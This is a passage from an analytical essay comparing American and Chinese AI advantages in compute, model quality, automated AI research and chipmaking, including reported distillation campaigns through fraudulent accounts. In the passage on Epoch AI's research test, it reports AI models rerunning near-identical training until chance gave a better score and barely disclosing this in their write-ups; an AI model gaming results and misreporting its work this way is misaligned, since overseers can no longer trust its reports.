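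The number of attempts needed also rises steeply with the length of the job. To match one attempt by the better model, the weaker one needs about three attempts on a 100-step job, eight on a 200-step job and 160 on a 500-step job. An eightfold advantage in copies would therefore make up for this small difference in reliability only on jobs of up to about 200 steps.

The British and American tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills include one task where running extra copies could help and one where it probably would not. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, a dozen independent attempts would give it a 72 percent chance of at least one success, about the best American model's rate on a single attempt. Real attempts would be less independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a failed attempt on a real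 network might alert the defenders. In the Chrome test, Kimi K3 never gained full control, and extra copies would probably have achieved almost nothing.

Running more copies of a weaker model substitutes best for quality when a computer can check the results and failures do no harm, as with mathematical proofs in a checkable language or code that has automated tests. In routine work such as translation, the weaker model may already be good enough, and more copies can do more of the work. Extra copies are a poor substitute for quality in long projects that nobody can test until the end and in one-time decisions.

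China now has the weaker models, so it has more reason to make repeated attempts, but it also has fewer chips to make them with. The United States would need to rely on repeated attempts only if China's models became better than its own, or if it slowed its own research as Parrack suggests.

### Why memory narrows the American advantage

Rated processing speed probably overstates the American lead in inference. Pilz and Khan put the US advantage at 10 to 1 in processing but only 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data from its memory to its processing circuits.

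Bandwidth matters because the chip has to fetch a model's active parameters from memory for every token the model writes. With 100 billion active parameters at one byte each, that is 100 gigabytes per token. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, moves 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can fetch the parameters 48 times a second. A single user would get 48 tokens a second while using about 1 percent of the chip's processing power. Developers therefore serve many users with each fetch. But the chip must also fetch a separate record of each user's conversation, and with long documents or long agent tasks, fetching these records takes up much of the bandwidth.

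ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that slow memory makes much of the rated speed of Chinese chips useless for inference. By its figures, Nvidia's B200 has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C (8 terabytes a second against 3.2). The B200's rated processing speed is more than three times as high. The Huawei chip is slower on both measures but has more bandwidth for each unit of processing speed. The same is true of the H20.

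Sales of older Nvidia chips would narrow the gap further. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that, per dollar, the H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth as the newer B300 but only 70 percent as much 8-bit processing. A Chinese buyer would therefore lose less in inference than in training. The H200 can't calculate in 4-bit numbers as the B300 can, but it can store a model in them, which halves the data it has to fetch compared with 8-bit storage.

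The next generation of chips favours the United States again. Nvidia's Vera Rubin has a memory bandwidth of over 22 terabytes a second. Huawei's 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has 4, according to Epoch AI. US export controls have covered high-bandwidth memory itself since December 2024, and Heim thought at the time that this would hurt China's ability to run AI more than its ability to train it.

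### Signs of a shortage

In February 2026 Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30 percent for new customers. The company explained that it needed to accommodate a rapid increase in users (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*).

Moonshot AI ran short of compute more visibly in July. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reports that the company stopped selling new subscriptions three days after releasing Kimi K3. In a statement quoted in TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026), Moonshot said two days of requests had brought its cluster close to capacity. It kept all available compute for existing subscribers and, according to The Next Web's *Kimi K3 is so popular Moonshot ran out of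 GPUs*, planned to admit new ones in batches.

Both accounts come from the companies, and high demand is a flattering explanation for turning customers away. American developers were also short of chips, even though they had several times as many as Chinese developers. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the Moonshot case shows that a Chinese developer can build a model close to the frontier and then be unable to serve everyone who wants it, as Heim predicted.

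Kimi K3 is also expensive by Chinese standards. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* lists its price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with the $10 for output that Epoch AI used for GPT-5 in 2025. CFR notes that the input price is higher than that of some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models. Scarce chips may be one reason, but Kimi K3 is also a very large model, and prices depend on how much profit a company wants. Fortune (2026) says Chinese models are usually cheap because developers accept low margins to win customers and because export controls forced them to get more out of weaker hardware. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, made a similar point about efficiency early in 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

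Token volumes would measure use more directly, but the available figures are hard to compare. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, a little over 30 trillion a day. Li (2026) says in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that a new cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards in Zhengzhou could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens. If so, 1 to 2 million such cards would meet all of it. ChinaTalk counted over 4 million chips in China, excluding smuggled ones, though many are slow and developers also need them for research. Either Moonshot is having trouble because chips are unevenly distributed among Chinese companies, or the Global Times figure is too optimistic.

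### Whether chips or users are the limit

Computing capacity is useful only if there is demand for it. In the ChinaTalk interview, the historian Chris Miller said that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which is odd for a country with a shortage. He suggested that Chinese demand might be weak. The events of 2026 make that explanation less likely today, at least for the developers of popular models.

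The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues more generally in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from a new general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy, which takes skilled people and suitable institutions. He argues that the United States rose in the late nineteenth century because it had enough engineers to use new machinery across its industries, not because it led in invention. Applied to AI, this suggests that the number of firms able to use a model may matter more than the number of copies available to them.

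Chinese policy puts adoption first. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Brookings researcher Kyle Chan said that the government's "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and public services, and that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to reach human-level AI. He added that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute alone determined the outcome. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the competition as a test of whole economic systems and no longer mainly a question of who has the most compute or the best model.

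Heim could accept most of this. Compute limits how much AI a country can use, and adoption determines how close it gets to that limit. If China used every chip it had, the United States would do less work only if it left more than seven eighths of its own idle, and rising rental prices suggest that few American chips are idle. A better form of the objection is that China could get more value out of each chip by using it in factories, as Scott Alexander expects. Miller doubts that this would be enough, because developers learn a great deal from consumers and office workers and would lose those lessons by neglecting them.

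Many American chips don't run virtual employees. Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose posts and advertisements for its users, and Google uses part of its own in the same way. Companies can reassign these chips if AI workers become more profitable, and Meta began moving towards frontier AI late that year. ByteDance also needs compute for recommendations, since TikTok depends on them. American developers also serve customers all over the world, so many of the extra virtual employees work for foreign firms, which is harder to reverse. Heim counts this as influence abroad, but the extra employees add less to American productivity than his tenfold figure suggests.

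Open-weight models also complicate the count, because a Chinese model doesn't need Chinese chips. The American company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Moonshot's shortage limits only the copies that Moonshot runs itself. But anyone else who wants to run Kimi K3 needs a group of data-centre chips, because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, about ten times the memory of Huawei's 950DT. CFR says that American firms make almost all the suitable chips. This supports Heim's argument, because if China publishes its best models, both countries can use them and the one with more chips can run more copies. The argument would be weaker if Chinese developers kept their best models to themselves, as Anthropic thinks they are starting to do.

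### Heim's ranking against Anthropic's

Anthropic ranks intelligence above adoption partly because better models attract more users. It also concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster and selling them cheaply around the world. This is close to the view of Heim, who considers parity between models neither permanent nor decisive.

Heim's ranking is the better guide to economic output, and Anthropic's to security, where a few months' lead can be enough to do serious damage. Anthropic's main example is its Mythos Preview model, which finds and combines software flaws by itself. Anthropic says that with access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Whoever has such a model first can find flaws that others don't know about, and a rival can't make up for that by running more copies of a model that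 fails to find them. For most jobs in an economy, such as answering customers or writing ordinary software, a model from six months earlier is usually adequate, and the number of copies decides how much work gets done.

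## When AI does the research: chips or better researchers

Copies of a model can also do AI research, and Anthropic's version of the claim depends on this. Once models do most of the research, chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments, so a country with fewer chips can keep up only if its AI researchers are better. Measurements from 2026 suggest that an eight-month lead in model quality could help research nearly as much as the whole American lead in compute. The United States currently has both leads, but there is much less evidence that either grows by itself.

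### Why research runs short of chips

Nobody can work out on paper whether a new training method will help, so researchers train models with and without it and compare the results. They try most ideas at small scale first, but the results can be misleading. The transformer's benefits, for example, hardly show at that scale. A convincing test may need a model close in size to the best ones.

A large developer today has far more chips than researchers, but AI systems that do research would reverse this. Suppose a developer has 2,000 researchers and a million H100s, and uses 900,000 of the chips for experiments, or 450 per researcher. If it runs AI researchers on the other 100,000 chips, at ten copies per chip, it gains a million researchers, and each has less than one chip for experiments. With many more ideas and much more code to test, researchers would wait longer for chips.

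In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list several possible bottlenecks in research. Labs need compute to run experiments, to run the AI researchers and to train the improved model. People can also remain scarce if AI agents can do only part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes more efficient models, which do more research per chip, from more capable ones, which take over tasks that only humans could do before. Until models can do all the tasks, a country with excellent human researchers has an advantage that chips can't replace.

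### A thousand times the talent

The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AIs close to superintelligence enlarge the pool of research talent 1,000-fold, each as productive as the best human researchers. Progress speeds up only 25-fold because the model holds compute constant, which limits both the largest training runs and the testing of new ideas. The group concludes that an eventual Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would barely matter. It adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, and infers that the company considers compute more important.

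A 25-fold speedup would still mean about two years of progress every month. The estimate also rests on judgement, because nobody has observed a lab with close to 1,000 times the usual talent.

The budget is weaker evidence of compute's importance than it looks, because spending also depends on prices. The ratio of compute to staff spending may also include compute that has little to do with research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59 to 75 percent of research money, which is only 1.4 to 3 times as much as staff.

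### Complements and substitutes

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It appears in the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Here F is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

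Suppose country A has 1 unit of compute and 100 units of research labour, while country B has 8 units of each. With equal weights, B's output is 8 whatever the value of σ. A's output depends on it heavily:

| Case | A's output | Labour A needs to match B |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.98 | No amount is enough |
| Borderline (σ = 1) | 10 | 64 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 30 | 22 |

In the first row, A's output could not exceed 2 even with unlimited labour. In the last row, A's researchers easily make up for its missing chips.

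But if A's 100 units of labour are AI models, their number also depends on chips. With equally good models, a country with eight times the compute can have eight times as many AI researchers and run eight times as many experiments, so its research effort is eight times as large whether labour and experiments are complements or substitutes. Its progress may be less than eight times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The elasticity of substitution matters to the country with fewer chips only if it has better models or more human talent.

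If the formula gives compute and labour equal weights, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 25-fold gain from 1,000 times the labour corresponds to a σ of about 0.96, which is a mild bottleneck. OpenAI's budget, with six-sevenths for compute, implies a tighter one. If σ is 1 and companies pay for each input in proportion to what it contributes, that split means 1,000 times the labour speeds up research only 2.7 times. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of two-thirds for compute, the gain is 10 times.

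Those figures count only the number of researchers, whereas the AI Futures Project also assumed that they would all be as good as the best humans. Two of its members asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if all of a lab's staff were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Multiplying 2.7 and 10 by six gives about 16 and 60, and the project's estimate of 25 falls between them. The estimate is therefore reasonable, though part of its support comes from the project members' own survey.

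With two-thirds of the weight on compute, a fourfold advantage in talent multiplies research output by 1.6, and an eightfold advantage in compute multiplies it by 4. Chinese talent would matter more than the AI Futures Project suggests, but it would not offset the compute advantage.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. If companies buy much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are probably substitutes; if companies hardly respond, the two are complements.

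The first version of the model treats raw compute as the input. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labour and compute can easily substitute for each other.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so the input is the number of such experiments. These experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not easily replace it. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

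The two versions disagree because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. The data are not enough to determine which price matters. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This effectively fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. But taking the size of the largest models into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version were right.

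### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argues that compute is a weaker bottleneck than economists' usual estimates suggest, since those estimates come from other industries. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is about 0.7. If the same value applied to compute and researchers in AI, with equal weights on each, progress would be limited to about six times today's speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Davidson finds any limit below ten times implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software, and most of these options have no equivalent in manufacturing.

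Davidson also notes that the usual estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research would change it by a factor of thousands or more. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever is abundant, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a lab in days.

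Davidson's most important reply is that more efficient methods let researchers run more experiments of the same quality on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only frontier-sized experiments count, and that efficiency does not increase the number of those. Davidson replies that this number has fallen considerably over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI compute, yet progress did not slow. This is a good point but not decisive, because companies also hired many more researchers during that decade, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments.

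Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage of compute would hardly matter at first but might stop the acceleration later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year. For less extreme outcomes, Davidson and Houlden estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that there is about a 60 percent chance that automated research fits more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it fits more than ten.

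If Davidson is right, the quality of the AI researchers matters most in the early months of automated research, and the number of chips matters more later.

### How good AI researchers were in 2026

Until recently, nobody had measured how efficiently AI models use experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this with eight research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second model wrote the code in every run, so programming skill had little effect on the scores. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

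A model scores 2 if it reaches the expert's result in 10 hours of computing instead of 20. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Opus 5.5 reached good results sooner than the best experts, but its final results were only 1.14 times as good as theirs. By that measure, models have doubled their performance every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks were unusually tidy, since each experiment that produced a model returned a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. None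 of the 540 AI submissions they classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the literature.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) directly tested whether AI models can invent new methods. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to develop a new method for the later stages of training. It then compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that technique too recently for either model to have seen it, and neither model had internet access.

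Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and mentioned this little or not at all in their write-ups. Anyone using such AI researchers would have to check their results, so human attention would remain a bottleneck.

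This test is harsh because it compares two AI models with one successful human paper, and many human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours would also have found nothing. Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the paper, but they still fell short of the original result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more case studies in which agents fell short, and argues that most tests of AI research cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

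Models can already help people a great deal without inventing anything. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. It randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

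### Quality and compute in one unit

Because Jaffe and Sherburn measure quality as a saving in compute, their result allows a rough comparison between a lead in models and a lead in chips. If efficiency doubles every three months, a lag of eight months is worth

2^(8/3) ≈ 6.3

A lab with AI researchers eight months out of date would need about six times as much compute to reach the same result. The American advantage in compute, counted by user, is about eight or nine to one. The two leads would be similar in size, and because they multiply, the combined advantage would be about fifty to one.

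This is only an illustration, but Jaffe and Sherburn's scores for Chinese models give it some support. Opus 5.5 was 3.9 times as efficient as Z.ai's GLM 5.3, which scored 0.59, and 5.1 times as efficient as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 0.45. At the three-month pace, a factor of 3.9 corresponds to a lag of about six months, which agrees with other measurements from 2026. However, the ranges for Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 overlap.

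The result depends heavily on which measure of progress one uses:

| Measure of progress | Pace | Value of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in *TasteVal*, central estimate | Doubles every 3 months | 6.3 times |
| The same, fast end of the range | Doubles every 1.7 months | 26 times |
| The same, slow end of the range | Doubles every 5 months | 3 times |
| Final results in *TasteVal* | Double every 14.6 months | 1.5 times |
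| METR's pilot study | 1.8 times faster with a model four or five months newer | About 3 times |

The pace since December 2025 may not last. So far models have improved mainly at tuning and combining known methods, and progress could slow when those run out.

The efficiency score also measures time on the same hardware, so a model that scores 2 needs half the time, but it can't necessarily do the same work in the same time with half the chips. A lab with eight times as many chips can run eight times as many experiments at once, but it still has to wait for them to finish before it can use the results to design the next ones. Better researchers are therefore especially valuable when each experiment depends on the last, and more chips when there are many independent ideas to test.

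A rival's access to the leader's models would undermine the comparison most. If Chinese developers can use the best American models through foreign accounts or intermediaries, their AI researchers are as good as anyone else's, and the factor of six disappears. Distillation might remove part of that factor. American companies can prevent this by keeping their best models to themselves, as Anthropic partly did when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The gap in research could then be larger than any comparison of public models shows. The gap in chips would remain either way, although a Chinese developer that rents an American model is also using American chips.

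### Whether a lead grows by itself

In Anthropic's loop, better models speed up the research that improves them. But new ideas get harder to find, so the loop accelerates only if each improvement increases the research models can do by a larger factor than it increases the research needed for the next improvement. Suppose every doubling in the efficiency of methods doubles the research a lab's AI models can do each month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time. The doublings then take 12 months, 9 months, and a little under 7 months. If each takes 2.5 times as much research, they take 12 months, 15 months, and almost 19 months.

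A follower might be on the same path as the leader, eight months behind. If the efficiency of methods doubles every 12 months, the leader's methods are 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's. If it doubles every 4 months, they are 4 times as efficient. Faster progress therefore widens the gap in what the models can do, even if the lead is still eight months. For the lead to grow in months too, the follower must progress more slowly than the leader, for example because it has fewer chips. Copying helps the follower keep up, and may have kept China's lag steady so far.

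If the condition fails, AI still helps research, but lasting progress depends on new chips. When doublings take 19 months, an eight-month lead makes the leader's methods only 1.3 times as efficient as the follower's. A country with eight times the compute would still develop better methods than a rival working alone. But if both countries' chip stocks grew equally fast, its advantage in methods would level off at some fixed multiple, so Anthropic's loop would preserve a lead but not compound it.

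Ho and Whitfill express the condition as a single number, the returns to research, which must be above 1 for the loop to accelerate. A value of 2 means that doubling research effort makes methods four times as efficient. When they measure effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates are above 1 in three areas of AI, with wide uncertainty. Their figures for OpenAI, which measure effort by staff and compute, imply a value of about 0.96. But these estimates assume that all research inputs grow together. If AI adds only labour, while two-thirds of research depends on a fixed stock of chips, the returns fall to a third of their value, and all the estimates drop below 1. More efficient methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, as Davidson points out, which would offset some of this reduction.

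Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method. *TasteVal* reports their finding that progress in methods can sustain itself only if a gain of one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research effort by about 17 percent. Reported speed-ups suggest only about 9 percent. The 9 percent figure leaves out gains from choosing better experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn add them, progress sustains itself across most of the plausible range, but only in a lab where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the money and experiments take more than about 30 percent, progress does not sustain itself at all. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies divide their research budgets in roughly this way.

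The condition therefore probably does not hold yet, which is consistent with China not having clearly fallen further behind. It could begin to hold quickly if models replaced the remaining human researchers, and forecasters now expect this sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence is its estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

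The sooner AI takes over research, the more the chips a country already has will matter. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, the chips in place at the end of 2026 will make up a third of the total a year later but only about 1 percent at the end of 2030. If AI takes over research in 2027, the present American advantage will largely determine how many AI researchers and experiments each country can run. If it happens in 2031, nearly all the chips that matter have yet to be made.

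## Which advantage lasts longer

A lead in compute should last for years, while a lead in model quality lasts only months unless the leader keeps building better models. Part of the reason is the usual one, that a rival can copy a model but not a chip. But the world's stock of chips is growing so fast that most of the chips that will be in use in 2029 have not been made yet, so the American lead in compute depends mainly on China's difficulty in making new ones, which will probably last until at least 2030.

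### What a rival can copy

Only one developer at a time can use a chip's processing capacity. While ByteDance rents a chip in Malaysia, no American company can run its own model on it. But ten developers can read about a training method and use it on the same day, and the inventor loses only exclusive use of it. Finished models are just as easy to share. Kimi K3 is one of the largest, and its 1.4 terabytes of parameters fit on a single hard drive.

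Chipmaking also consists largely of knowledge, so a rival could in principle copy it. But the AI Futures Project points out that the best chips require a machine that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has ever built. This machine and the factories that use it protect the lead in compute better than the chips themselves do.

### How a lead in models spreads

Developers learn one another's methods by reading published papers and model documentation and by using the models. They also hire each other's best researchers at higher salaries and ask them about their old employer's methods. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. A government could confine researchers to a military base without phones, but many would quit, so the group expects some leakage to continue through 2028.

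A developer that learns a method still has to train its own model, which takes months. An open-weight release removes this step, because anyone can download the finished model. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so at present these releases transfer more model quality out of China than into it. Stealing a closed model's parameters also avoids the training, but it doesn't give the thief the ability to build the next model.

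Distillation trains a weaker model to copy a stronger model's behaviour without copying its parameters. The stronger model can supply answers to train on, write practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. American companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

### The allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million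 exchanges in about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

The US government made the same charge. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns based mainly in China, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement", CyberScoop reported. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

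Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Anthropic's Fable 5 had become public only 15 days before Kimi K3, and joked about a world record for training a frontier model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the charge and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies allege that Moonshot used the data in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the last stages of training. Two weeks is a short but possible time for those stages, so Xian's reply would settle the matter only if the charge were that Moonshot had trained the whole model on Fable 5.

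The Chinese government's first response, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation is common in both countries. American companies also disagree about distillation. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter defending it as an essential technique and asking policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection.

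Outsiders can't check the companies' account data, and Anthropic uses its allegations to argue for tighter chip controls. Still, several accusers describe similar behaviour, and Kimi K3's tendency to call itself Claude also supports the allegations. Chinese developers probably distil American models on a large scale, but it is harder to establish how much they gain from it.

### What distillation leaves to be done

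In the CFR interview, Chris McGuire argued that distillation replaces only part of training and that the rest still needs compute. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, Kratsios conceded in his memo that distilled copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals.

A rough calculation supports McGuire. If each of Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 58 billion tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, almost 600 times as many. A thousand H800s running at a quarter of their peak speed would need about 19 hours to train a model of V4-Pro's size on the distilled tokens, compared with 15 months for the pre-training.

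Training on distilled answers therefore adds very little to the large amount of compute needed to build a model. Even a small number of these answers can help a lot, because they show the model how to carry out long tasks that ordinary web text rarely demonstrates. But the developer must first have a model good enough to learn from them. If the developer uses the stronger model to write tasks for reinforcement learning, its own model must also attempt those tasks many times, on the developer's own chips.

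Anthropic goes further than McGuire and says that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. The calculation gives little support for this, because the American company's chips produce the answers and training on those answers takes less than a day. Chip controls limit what a Chinese developer can do before and after distillation much more than they limit the distillation itself.

Anthropic can slow the copying of a model by restricting access to it, as it did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. But by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry. Z.ai may have learned from the public models that followed Mythos Preview, or worked out the methods itself. If that warning is right, the lead that Anthropic considered most important for security lasted less than six months. GLM-5.3 is further behind at research, so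 Anthropic had not lost its whole lead.

### How fast a share of chips can change

Suppose the world has 100 chips and a country owns 5. A year later the world has 300, and the country has obtained 20 percent of the 200 new ones, or 40 chips. It now has 45 of 300, which is 15 percent. Its share has tripled in a year, although nobody lost a chip. If s is a country's share of the stock, a its share of new chips, and g the factor by which the world's stock grows in a year, then its share a year later (ignoring chips that wear out) is:

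s′ = (s + a × (g − 1)) / g

The difference between s and a shrinks by a factor of g every year, so with fast growth, a country's share of the stock soon approaches its share of new chips, whatever share it started with. The next table applies the formula to the example and to the opposite case, a country with 15 percent of the stock that gets only 3 percent of new chips.

| Yearly growth of the stock | From 5%, with 20% of new chips: after 1 year | After 2 years | From 15%, with 3% of new chips: after 1 year | After 2 years |
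|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | 15% | 18% | 7% | 4% |
| 2.5 times (recent growth in sales of compute) | 14% | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| 2.1 times (projected growth of Nvidia's output) | 13% | 17% | 9% | 6% |

The choice of rate hardly changes the result, although the last two rates describe the production of new chips rather than the total stock. The stock grows at the same rate as production only if production has grown steadily for some time. The third rate comes from Epoch AI's projection that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028.

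The chips a country already has secure its position for only a year or two. China could buy a large share of new chips if the US government allowed it. Otherwise, China has to make them, smuggle them or rent them abroad.

### Whether China can make its own

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, and most forecasts compare its output with Nvidia's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These often-quoted figures come from his high case, which assumes Huawei makes twice as many chips as the upper end of most public estimates. In his median case, Huawei produces under 3 percent as much compute as Nvidia, falling to 1 percent by 2027.

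Huawei's share falls in both cases even though its output grows, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire expects the best Nvidia chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by late 2027, up from five times in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is under 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6 percent given the uncertainty in the estimate. If Huawei used only memory from Chinese factories, its output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's or less through 2028.

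Two technical obstacles explain most of the gap. The first is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. ASML's newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which prints very fine patterns, but export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, uses older machines and has to print each layer in several passes, which is slower and causes more defects. According to Epoch AI, fewer than half of the chips SMIC made this way worked in 2025, compared with 90 percent at Taiwan's TSMC. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

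High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the second obstacle and currently the more limiting one. It consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that data can move quickly between the two. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) that Samsung shipped 7 million of these in the month between the controls' announcement and their enforcement. The stockpile is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

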